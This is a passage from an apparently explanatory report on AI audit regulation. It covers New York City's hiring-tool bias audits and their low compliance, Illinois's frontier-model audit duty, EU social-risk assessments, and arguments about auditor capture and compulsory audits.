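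The federal government is also developing a voluntary procedure for vetting models before release. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to share the details only with selected companies. If the criteria stay secret, a hospital or foreign ministry that hears a model has passed will not know what standards the model met.

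### New York City's experience with hiring tools

New York City has enforced an audit requirement since July 2023, and its experience shows how such a requirement can fail. Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs or promotion. Before an employer uses such a tool, an independent auditor must calculate how often it selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios and tell candidates about the tool.

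The city's rules on independence are fairly strict. The auditor can't have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and can't have a job with, or a significant financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor. But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. A company whose recruiters look at the software's score alongside a CV can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

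In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might have ignored its duty.

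Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could comply with it while using a biased tool. But publishing a ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected candidate to sue, and a $500 fine is a much smaller threat than a discrimination case.

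Enforcement did little to change this calculation. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they haven't been told about. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

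Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Its audit duty covers a small number of very large companies, and revenue is much easier to verify than how much a score influences a recruiter. Training compute is harder for outsiders to check, but these companies mostly advertise their frontier models. Illinois is more exposed to another weakness of the New York City law, that a company can satisfy the auditor without meeting any outside safety standard.

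### Social effects and other languages

The Digital Services Act covers social effects most broadly. Companies must assess risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being, and an auditor checks each year whether they have. They must also account for regional and linguistic differences, so an auditor could fault OpenAI for assessing self-harm risks only in English when many of its users write in Polish. The EU code of practice requires companies to consider harmful manipulation and, more loosely, other risks to health, rights and society.

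Illinois requires developers to list the languages a model supports, but not to test the model in each one. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but does not require an outside audit of whether the procedure works. The audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 measure discrimination, a social effect, but not how a hiring tool treats candidates who write in a second language.

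None of these laws would give the Nigerian health ministry an audit of dose advice in Hausa. The ministry could learn from the developer's published report whether Hausa is officially supported, and a published Illinois audit might reveal weak control over updates. The ministry has to rely on its contract for anything more.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

The Illinois audit duty begins at $500 million in annual revenue, which deals fairly well with the objection opponents can raise about the cost of compulsory audits. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue at that level, compared with 10% for a company that earns $10 million a year. However, the threshold also means that a company with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world and not need an audit.

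Capture is harder to deal with. A law that requires audits guarantees auditors a market, and they may compete for clients by being lenient. Illinois lets companies choose their auditors and has no body like the one Brundage and colleagues propose to inspect auditors' work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter entry rules.

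Legislators may also write standards before anyone knows what a good audit looks like. If a 2023 law had prescribed single-question tests in English, companies might still be paying for them. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise or lag behind the industry. Illinois avoids prescribing tests by referring to generally accepted standards. Frontier AI auditing has hardly any, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts and both claim to have followed the Act. Waiting for standards could take a long time, however, because few people will pay to develop them until somebody needs an audit.

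Access that companies grant voluntarily has so far gone deeper than any state law requires. The Illinois Act, for example, has no clause that would clearly have entitled METR to study Anthropic's internal records as it did. But a company can refuse further access or, as with the *Frontier Risk Report*, reserve the right to withdraw silently. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants the largest companies to submit to third-party audits and regulators to be able to update the requirements as the technology changes.

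It seems better for legislators to set the terms of an audit and leave the testing methods to a regulator. Legislators already know enough from financial auditing to decide who may audit, what records the auditor can demand, what the company must publish and what happens if it refuses. They know much less about how to test a model, and a regulator can revise testing rules more quickly than a legislature can. A legal minimum might tempt some companies to offer auditors less access than they now do voluntarily, so the law should protect the auditor's right to publish what access it asked for and what it received.
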